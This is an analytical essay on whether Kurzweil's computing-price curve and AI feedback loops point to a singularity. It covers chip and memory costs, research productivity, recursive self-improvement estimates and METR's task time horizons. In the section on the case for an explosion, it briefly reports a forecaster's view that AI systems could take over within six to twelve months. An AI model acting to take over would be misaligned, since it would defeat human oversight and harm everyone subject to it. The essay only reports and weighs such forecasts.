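This limit wouldn't appear directly on Kurzweil's chart, which counts the purchase price of a computer but not its electricity. The omission makes little difference for now, since Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity at about $3,000 over five years. But even if the chips were free, a buyer would still pay for electricity and so would get only 11 times as much computation per dollar. If the free chips were also 207 times as efficient, the total gain would be about 2,300 times. Unless electricity became cheaper, that is the largest improvement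 over the H100 that ordinary chips could offer.

At the central limit, a machine that performed 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per second, Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for one brain, would need only two watts. A machine that performed 10²⁶, his higher level, would need 21 gigawatts, the output of about 20 large nuclear reactors. Even if the true limit were 25 times higher, two standard deviations above the central estimate, the second machine would need 850 megawatts, far too much power for a $1,000 computer.

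A principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961 sets a deeper limit for any computer that erases information: erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A machine that performed 10²⁶ operations per second and erased one bit in each would draw about 290 kilowatts, and its electricity would cost around $250,000 a year. Kurzweil's 2005 book discusses reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, as a way around this limit. His forecast for 2045 therefore depends on a new kind of computer as well as better chips.

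### Each doubling takes more researchers

Chips can also become harder to improve long before they reach a physical limit. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling the transistor density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They treat the growth rate of density as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. Density kept growing at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose, so productivity must have fallen. They put the decline at 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

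Falling research productivity is close to the opposite of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, in which each advance makes the next one easier. But the industry kept up the pace for more than 40 years. Bloom and colleagues conclude that growth stayed exponential because companies increased their research effort enough to offset the fall in productivity.

To keep density doubling every two years until 2045, the industry would need about 3.6 times as many researchers as in 2026. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, density would keep growing, but more slowly. If it doubled every two years at first, and each doubling made the next one harder by as much as in the past, the doubling time would be 4.6 years after 19 years. Density would have risen about 70-fold by then, compared with about 720-fold if it had kept doubling every two years.

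Spending more on research gets harder as the number of researchers grows, though AI systems that can do chip research would reduce the need for more people. Bloom and colleagues' figures cover only transistor density, so they exclude design improvements like those that raised the performance per dollar of AI chips.

### Memory prices went into reverse

The sharpest recent break in the trend came from demand. DRAM, the main memory in computers, had been getting cheaper for decades. In the last quarter of 2025, contract prices rose by 45% to 50%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). They rose by another 90% to 95% in the next quarter. For the rest of 2026, TrendForce estimated quarterly rises of about 80%, 40% and 20%, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026)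 reports. Together these rises would make memory more than eight times as expensive as in the third quarter of 2025. J.P. Morgan projects a smaller increase, to more than five times the price at the start of 2024 by the end of 2026.

AI companies are buying memory of all kinds, but the biggest strain on supply comes from high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor. It uses roughly four times as much silicon wafer as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make nearly all the world's memory, moved production toward these more profitable chips, leaving less for everyone else. A 32-gigabyte memory kit for a home computer cost about $392 in August 2026, compared with $110 to $140 a year earlier.

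TechSpot's *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (2026) reports the computer scientist Daniel Lemire's finding that prices per unit are back at 2007 levels. The decline in memory prices had already slowed considerably before the shortage. A five- to eightfold rise can return prices to their 2007 level only if they had fallen by about the same factor since then, or by roughly 10% a year. Memory prices once fell 36% a year, the long-run rate in Farmer and Lafond's data. At that rate, they would have fallen more than 3,000-fold in 18 years, and the same rise would have undone only four or five years of progress.

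The shock was also far outside the past range. TrendForce forecast in August that server memory would cost about 270% more by the end of the year. Measured against the long-run trend, that increase is between four and five times the typical yearly shock in Farmer and Lafond's memory series. If shocks followed a bell curve, one this large would occur less than once in 100,000 years. Forecast ranges based on that series are therefore too narrow, at least for the next few years.

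Higher memory prices have made whole computers more expensive. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro have asked some customers for up to 45% more than the agreed price, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI server buyers face surprise price hikes after signing contracts* reports. One buyer took Dell to court over an extra $62 million to $70 million on a $549 million order. TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* puts the rise at 20% to 30% or more for servers with AI chips, where the processors make up most of the cost. Ordinary servers, which contain more memory relative to their price, cost at least three times as much as before.

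For AI servers, the price rises are a modest setback so far. When performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, a price rise of 20% to 30% cancels five to eight months of progress. Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, before most of the price rises. The sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, made in January 2026, also use a single price for each type of chip, such as $25,000 for every H100 since 2022, so they would not show a price rise on an existing model. Kurzweil's chart would show no reversal either, because it plots only record-holders.

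Whether the shock is temporary depends on how soon manufacturers can add capacity. Memory shortages take at least 18 to 24 months to fix, according to Dell's Drew Schulke in El Economista's *La inteligencia artificial está revirtiendo el abaratamiento de los productos de cómputo*. SK Group's chairman has said this one could last until 2030. Memory makers profit from expectations of scarcity, but an outside analyst at KB Securities also expects demand to grow by 25% in 2027 and supply by only 18%.

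The shrinking quarterly rises suggest that the worst of the increase is over, and high prices give buyers a reason to economize. Nvidia is reportedly considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve for one of its next chips. Each chip would have a third less memory, but the same memory supply would be enough for 50% more chips. Still, prices might not return to the old trend when the shortage ends. Hard-drive prices fell more slowly after the Thai floods of 2011 than they had before.

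In Kurzweil's model, higher spending on computing speeds up progress. In this case it raised prices, because factories take years to build. The profits may later pay for more factories and better memory, so the effect he describes could still appear over a decade.

### Money, power and construction

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold that year, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

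Cheaper chips account for less than half of this growth. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows by 49%, spending must be growing by nearly 70% a year. At that rate, spending would rise more than 18,000-fold by 2045. Even from $100 billion a year, it would grow to many times the size of the present world economy, so its growth has to slow long before then.

Finance may constrain the trend sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings. Dan Stanzione, who directs a supercomputing center at the University of Texas, told El Economista that the AI industry needs $3 trillion to $4 trillion in revenue within three or four years, or investment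 will have to fall.

Electricity sets another limit on growth. Stanzione puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centers at about 70 gigawatts. If that capacity doubled every year, it would pass the world's present average electricity generation, about 3,500 gigawatts, in less than six years.

Data center construction has so far kept up surprisingly well. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site now has computing power equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, and Meta plans one equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. The recent trend would put the record at about 6 million by then, so either another company will build a larger site or the pace will slow.

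None of these limits would directly make a chip worse value. A company that can't get enough electricity buys fewer chips, and weaker demand might even lower their price for a while. But lower sales could slow later progress. If Wright's law holds, slower growth in production would mean slower improvement in price-performance. Less revenue would also pay for fewer researchers, while each doubling takes more of them.

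Political events could have similar effects. A war over Taiwan could cause a much larger shock than the memory shortage, because most of the world's advanced processors are made there. Export controls mainly change who can buy the best chips. An AI data center Huawei built with its own chips has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Governments or companies could also agree to pause AI development. A short pause would hardly affect chip prices, but a long one would remove much of the demand that pays for new factories.

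### What could replace today's chips?

Some of the candidates for Kurzweil's next paradigm are already products, while others have barely left the laboratory.

| Candidate | What it could improve | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized AI chips | Less circuitry per calculation | In mass production |
| Stacked chips | Shorter wires and faster access to memory | In mass production for memory and some processors |
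| Computing inside memory, often with analog signals | Less energy spent on moving data | Test chips and niche products |
| Optical computing | Less energy spent on moving data | Light carries data between machines, but optical processors are experimental |
| Carbon nanotubes | Less energy per switch | A working processor with about 14,000 transistors in 2019 |
| Reversible computing | Energy use below Landauer's limit | Small test circuits |
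| Quantum computing | Much faster solutions to certain problems | Experimental machines, unsuited to most ordinary computing |

Of the ways past the power limit, specialized chips are the furthest along. The National Academies correctly identified them as promising in 2011. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

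Kurzweil expected stacking to take over from shrinking. AMD already bonds extra memory directly on top of some processors, which helps because the small memory cells inside processors stopped shrinking at about 5 nanometers. But stacking reduces cost less than shrinking did, because each added layer is another piece of silicon to pay for, while shrinking fit more transistors on the same wafer. Heat is also harder to remove from the middle of a stack. Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which both involve joining chips together, were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025.

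Lowering the voltage probably offers more room for improvement. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) gives a minimum of about 0.2 volts, a fifth of the usual level at the time. The energy used per switching operation is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a drop to that minimum would cut it 25-fold. Simple circuits already work at 0.2 volts, but they run slowly, so a buyer would need more of them to get the same speed.

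Reversible computing involves the same trade-off. Its circuits recover most of the energy of each switch only if they switch slowly, so a reversible computer needs many more transistors to reach a given speed. The extra transistors were affordable when transistors were becoming 20% to 30% cheaper every year. With the cost per transistor flat or rising, a reversible computer could use far less electricity than a conventional one but perform fewer calculations per second for $1,000.

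## Would enough cheap computing bring a singularity?

Cheap computing would probably not bring a singularity by itself. It made the AI of 2026 affordable, but companies also needed better training methods and had to spend far more on each new model. A singularity would require AI that speeds up its own improvement enough for progress to keep accelerating without extra people, chips or money from outside. Evidence up to mid-2026 suggests this feedback is still too weak, though it is getting stronger and nobody has measured it well.

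### The complexity brake

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 relied on neuroscientists building working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, which would serve as the software.

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged this in *Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their case. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and they saw three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. Understanding the brain by then would take a massive acceleration of science, and they instead expected a "complexity brake", the opposite of the law of accelerating returns. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, they argue that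 the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

In his rebuttal, reprinted in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book and had cited only his 2001 essay. His main counterargument was that the brain's design is simpler than it looks because it repeats the same patterns many times. *Kurzweil responds to PZ Myers* (2010), a blog post about his dispute with a biologist, quotes an earlier version of this argument, in which he used the genome to answer the claim that a system comparable to the brain would take trillions of lines of code.

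The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce this to about 50 million bytes, and that half of those concern the brain. He also estimated that a brain has about 100 trillion connections, far too many for 25 million bytes to specify one by one. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing circuits, and experience then adjusts those circuits.

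Kurzweil was right that the rules are much shorter than a description of an adult brain. But a short set of rules can still be very hard to discover, and a genome works only inside a cell, whose chemistry those 25 million bytes don't describe.

Kurzweil also denied that software was lagging behind hardware. He cited a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. That is only one well-defined problem, but it shows software can sometimes improve faster than chips.

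The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon raised a different objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that engineers can scan and simulate a system without understanding it.

### Trained networks, not copied brains

Allen and Greaves were right to doubt the timetable for brain science. In 2024 an international team published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. If the number of neurons researchers can map doubled every year, the rate Kurzweil gave for brain databases, they could map a whole human brain in about 2043. They would still have to turn the map into a working model.

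The advance came from training neural networks from scratch. A network starts with random connection strengths. It predicts the next word in a text, and a program calculates how wrong the prediction was and slightly adjusts every connection to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the network has abilities that nobody programmed. Neuroscience inspired some early network designs, but this procedure doesn't need a brain scan.

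The outcome partly supports each side in the 2011 exchange. The program that defines and trains a network is short compared with the billions of numbers the network learns, much as Kurzweil thought the genome's rules were short compared with the brain they produce. Cannon was right that engineers didn't need to understand the brain, though they didn't need to scan it either. The complexity brake may well slow brain science, but AI developers didn't have to wait for brain science to advance.

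By late 2026, AI exceeds the best people in some fields. For example, an OpenAI model produced a proof resolving the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The futurist Ramez Naam cites this proof in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), an essay skeptical that an intelligence explosion is imminent. He explains that AI does best in fields such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, where computers can check answers automatically and generate unlimited practice problems. He adds that even the strongest models need far more training data than people do, struggle to learn from ongoing experience, and sometimes fail at tasks people find easy.

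AI also does much of AI research, but it still needs supervision. According to company data that Naam reproduces, Anthropic's models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but complete none autonomously. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

### Spending supplied most of the computation

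Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips about 1.5-fold. Together these account for the whole increase, since 3.5 times 1.5 is slightly more than five. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the growth came from better performance per dollar and the rest from higher spending.

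Companies achieved a 10,000-fold increase in computing in less than six years. With budgets fixed at their 2020 level, the same increase would have taken about 23 years at the current rate of improvement in chips, 1.5-fold a year, and nearly 18 years at Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months. The 1.5-fold rate covers only the years since 2023, but no plausible rate for 2020 to 2023 would cut the 23 years to less than six.

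Better algorithms also reduced the amount of computation a model needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports one estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Combining that with the growth in training computation gives about a 15-fold increase a year.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of combined growth |
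|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.5 | 15% |
| Spending on training | 3.4 | 45% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 | 40% |

These shares are rough. Other estimates put the yearly gain from algorithms as high as tenfold, and some new algorithms help only very large models, so part of that gain depends on more computation. But price-performance, the only one of the three on Kurzweil's chart, made the smallest direct contribution.

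### Nearly the right date, by another route

In late 2025, companies paid about $57,000 instead of $1,000 for 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of one brain's computing power. The higher price is a small obstacle for a company that trains one model and serves millions of customers with it. AI could therefore arrive near his dates even though computing fell behind his curve.

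Japan's K computer, which cost more than $1 billion, passed 10¹⁶ cps in 2011, but human-level AI did not follow. Training a modern network also takes far more computation than a brain-scale computer could supply in a reasonable time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Even if a $1,000 computer had reached 10¹⁶ cps that year, as Kurzweil's formula predicted, it would have needed more than 60 years to perform that many operations.

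Kurzweil predicted that cheap personal hardware would come first, then models of the brain, then human-level AI. The hardware was late by his original standard, and the brain models have not arrived, so the progress of AI toward human level doesn't confirm his price curve.

The rapid progress is better evidence for Kurzweil's broader belief that enormous amounts of computation would make machines intelligent. That progress also required falling prices. By his figures, a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, so a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would have cost more than $1 trillion in 2005.

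The price of computing will matter more once training budgets stop growing so quickly. If spending stayed constant, training computation would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, and an increase that now takes one year would take four.

### When does a feedback loop sustain itself?

I. J. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would follow once machines could design better machines. But an explosion also requires each improvement to lead to another that is at least as large.

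Suppose an AI company makes its algorithms 10% more efficient, and the better AI then helps its researchers find further improvements. If those add 5%, the next round adds 2.5%, and the gains keep halving, the total approaches 20%. If every 10% leads to another 10%, progress continues at a steady pace. If 10% leads to 15%, and 15% to 22.5%, progress accelerates by itself. The strength of this feedback loop is the ratio of each gain to the one before, which is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in these examples.

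Cunningham and colleagues calculate this ratio by multiplying three numbers:

- How much does extra research effort improve algorithms? They estimate 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year.
- How much do better algorithms improve AI? They estimate 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many tests of AI ability.
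- How much does more capable AI add to research effort? They found almost no direct evidence.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than one. Given the first two estimates, this would require each extra ECI point to raise research effort by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the missing number, the productivity gain per point, from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

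Repeating the calculation with other figures shows that the result depends heavily on productivity. Technical workers in a separate survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

| Assumed gain in research productivity | Gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times over 16 points | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times over 16 points | 4% | 0.29 |
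| 4 times over 16 points | 9% | 0.59 |
| 4 times, all during the last 8 points | 19% | 1.2 |

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, so its present strength would be 0.1 to 0.2. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI would then have raised research productivity by only about 30% to 60% over the 16 points. That is close to the lower end of METR's survey results and far below the Anthropic figure.

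The higher figure is doubtful because people judge their own productivity poorly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and add that faster work on some tasks doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount.

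However, averaging over 16 points may hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the most recent eight points, the loop would already sustain itself, as the last row shows. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing. The loop was probably too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, but by a less certain margin than Naam's range suggests.

### The case for an explosion

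The strongest recent evidence for an intelligence explosion is METR's study of unpublished data from the AI company Anthropic. METR concluded that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration in AI progress in late 2025, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of it. The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes this finding in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, but cautions that it rests on many assumptions and on data that outsiders can't check.

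Smith also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research with mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but three years later AI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Patel argues that in AI research, as in mathematics, a computer can check the answers and many discoveries take persistence more than genius. He estimates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

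Some forecasters expect this soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Even if METR is right about Anthropic, the loop may not be strong enough to sustain itself. A weaker loop still amplifies progress from more chips and researchers. At a strength of 0.2, it would eventually make that progress 1.25 times as fast, and at 0.59, about 2.4 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.59)). An acceleration caused mostly by AI could therefore mean only that the loop had become stronger while remaining below the threshold.

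Patel's comparison with mathematics also leaves out the computing needed to check results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing, but testing a new training method may mean training a large model. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. Researchers who worked 50 times as fast would soon have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

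AI might also automate only part of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each account for half the cost. Making one free would only double efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term "growth spurts" for periods when progress accelerates until the slower process holds it back.

*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the Interconnects website, revives Allen's complexity brake. It argues that AI systems will become central to AI research, but that adding more of them will lead to more repetition and wasted work. Smith describes a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

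None of these obstacles clearly rules out an explosion. Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper say in a note on it (METR, 2026) that they can't exclude a long and rapid acceleration. They call their estimates very loose and want AI companies to publish more data.

### How long does each round take?

Ord points out that each round of a feedback loop takes time, because each AI system has to design, train and test its successor. If every round takes the same time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite in a finite time. Infinite growth would require the rounds to keep getting shorter, quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a limited period.

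He illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which applies the idea to the price of computing. Suppose AI does all the research needed to make computers faster. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. In the model, the speed becomes infinite after four years.

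The growing difficulty of chip research would not by itself stop this loop. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling of transistor density takes about 15% more research than the one before. But in Solomonoff's model each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so each doubling would take more than 40% less time than the one before, and the model would reach infinity in slightly less than five years.

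The model fails because research isn't the only step. Someone also has to build the factories, install the machines and produce the chips, and those steps can't all speed up with the researchers. If a doubling could never take less than a year, the acceleration would stop once computing doubled every year, which is roughly the pace Kurzweil's formula required between 2005 and 2023.

Software rounds can be much shorter, which is why the current debate is mostly about algorithms. But training and testing still take time, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten a round to nearly zero. This makes a mathematical singularity unlikely, but it doesn't rule out Kurzweil's, since he expected growth to remain finite.

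### Does cheaper computing take over the economy?

AI could also improve very quickly at research and mathematics without having a similar effect on the rest of the economy. When Kurzweil's book appeared in 2005, the Australian economist John Quiggin considered how cheap computing would affect overall growth. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2005) describes two possible outcomes. Computers might do mostly the same things as before, only faster and at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would decline toward zero. Or digital technology might keep taking over other activities, as it had with photography and music, so that more and more of the economy improved as quickly as computers did.

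The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity is one, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, and total spending stays the same. When the price falls, total spending rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one.

In the table, computing starts at 1% of the economy and its price halves ten times, which would take 17 years at the current rate for AI chips. The rest of the economy stays the same size. The last column shows computing's share multiplied by its rate of improvement, which is about 0.40 a year in natural log units.

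| Elasticity | Computation bought | Spending on computation | Share of the original economy | Contribution to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times | one thirty-second | 0.03% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1 | 1,024 times | unchanged | 1% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 2 times | 2% | 0.8 percentage points |
| 1.5 | 32,768 times | 32 times | 32% | 13 percentage points |

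Quiggin calls an elasticity of one a "knife-edge" because any other value eventually takes the economy off its steady path. In 2005 he thought the true value was slightly above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, even a thousandfold fall in price only doubles computing's share, so the economy could move off that path very slowly.

The elasticity also needn't stay constant. Quiggin notes that many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where steady gains in accuracy take exponentially more computation. A commenter on the post objected that elasticity is an effect, not a cause, since demand will respond strongly to lower prices only if computers become able to do almost any job. On that view, an elasticity measured before modern AI can't predict demand for computers that can do research.

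Recent sales suggest that demand for computing responds strongly to price. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar is improving 1.5-fold. If lower prices were the only cause, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.3. But buyers also wanted more chips because AI models had become more useful, so the response to price must be smaller.

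Nordhaus, who compiled the long series of computing prices, looked for broader signs of a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that information technology can keep speeding up growth only if it readily replaces other goods that people buy or other inputs that companies use. If it does, information should take a growing share of spending as it gets cheaper. Owners of capital, which includes computers and software, should also receive a growing share of national income, and productivity and wages should rise faster and faster.

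Most of his seven tests were negative. Productivity growth, for example, had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in total capital had both risen, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was near. His data predate the recent advances in AI, so they are little help in predicting what AI will do now that it can perform some research.

Later evidence shows only small effects of AI on companies. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

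Small effects so far don't rule out large ones later. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that tasks only people can do would normally hold growth back, but that automating new tasks quickly enough could overcome this. Even then, if the feedback were only slightly stronger than explosive growth requires, that growth might take decades to appear in economic output.

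## Do direct measurements of AI ability give a better curve to extend?

A curve of AI ability is better than a curve of computing prices for forecasting a few years ahead, because it doesn't require Kurzweil's conversion from computing power to intelligence. But the best-known ability curve covers only seven years, and its pace has roughly doubled in that time. It also measures success on tidy software tasks, so a forecaster still has to work out what that success means for ordinary work.

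### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure to compare early and recent models, because early models all score near zero on an exam that is hard for a recent one.

The study used 170 tasks. The 66 shortest take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours, such as writing a data-conversion program, which takes about an hour. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Software scores every answer.

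METR then timed human professionals on the same tasks. They worked in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timings.

Each model tried each task about eight times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

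P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon that reaches 80% success on 12-minute tasks would complete about 36% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

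The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for its o3 (2025). The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for people, and that an AI system that completes the task is typically several times faster than a person. People often mistake the time horizon for the length of time an AI can work alone.

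### A steady trend that was too slow

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. At seven months per doubling, it would double 2.9 times over the next twenty months and reach about seven hours in November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A forecaster who extended six years of steady data would have predicted about a quarter of the longest measured horizon.

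The result depends on which models the forecaster uses to estimate the rate. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, it also calculated doubling times for shorter periods. The table starts each projection from one hour in March 2025.

| Models used to estimate the rate | Doubling time | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 7 hours |
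| 2024 only | 143 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023, estimated in January 2026 | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024, estimated in January 2026 | 89 days | about 120 hours |

The last two rates include models released after March 2025, so nobody could have used them then. The second rate was available, and it would have given a much better forecast than the full record. On the long trend, Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029, but noted that the recent trend would bring it in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in the faster rate because it came from only seven leading models.

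Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had to choose between the same two rates in January 2026. Extending the old trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that this forecast already felt much too conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In November, METR measured 27 hours, close to her January median, though on different tasks.

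Kurzweil's formula failed in the opposite way, by predicting a speed-up that didn't happen. Forecasters therefore can't rely on constant growth rates to predict more accurately than rising ones, or the reverse.

At the present pace, the one-month horizon would arrive around September 2027. If the doubling time returned to seven months, it would arrive in mid-2028. The dates are close because only 2.6 doublings remain.

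### Too few long tasks

Horizons became harder to measure as they grew. METR's enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. By April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR responded with the harder tasks in the November report.

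METR's own checks suggest that its time horizons for the best models may be too long. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting inaccurate task lengths could lower them by about 30%, with anything from no change to a 60% reduction possible. Leaving out publicly available tasks, which a model might have seen in training, lowered the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%.

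These large measurement errors change a forecast only slightly. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 30% reduction delays any given level by less than two months, and a 60% reduction by less than five.

Another problem is the scale METR uses for task difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, but METR's line treats these two tenfold increases as equal.

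This weakens the evidence from 2023 and 2024, when the leading models crossed that easy stretch. In METR's revised figures, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of one hour. But the growth since then, from one hour to 27 hours, is entirely above the easy stretch, so this unevenness in the scale can't explain the recent speed-up.

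### Half the time is a low bar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. The measured horizon does depend heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

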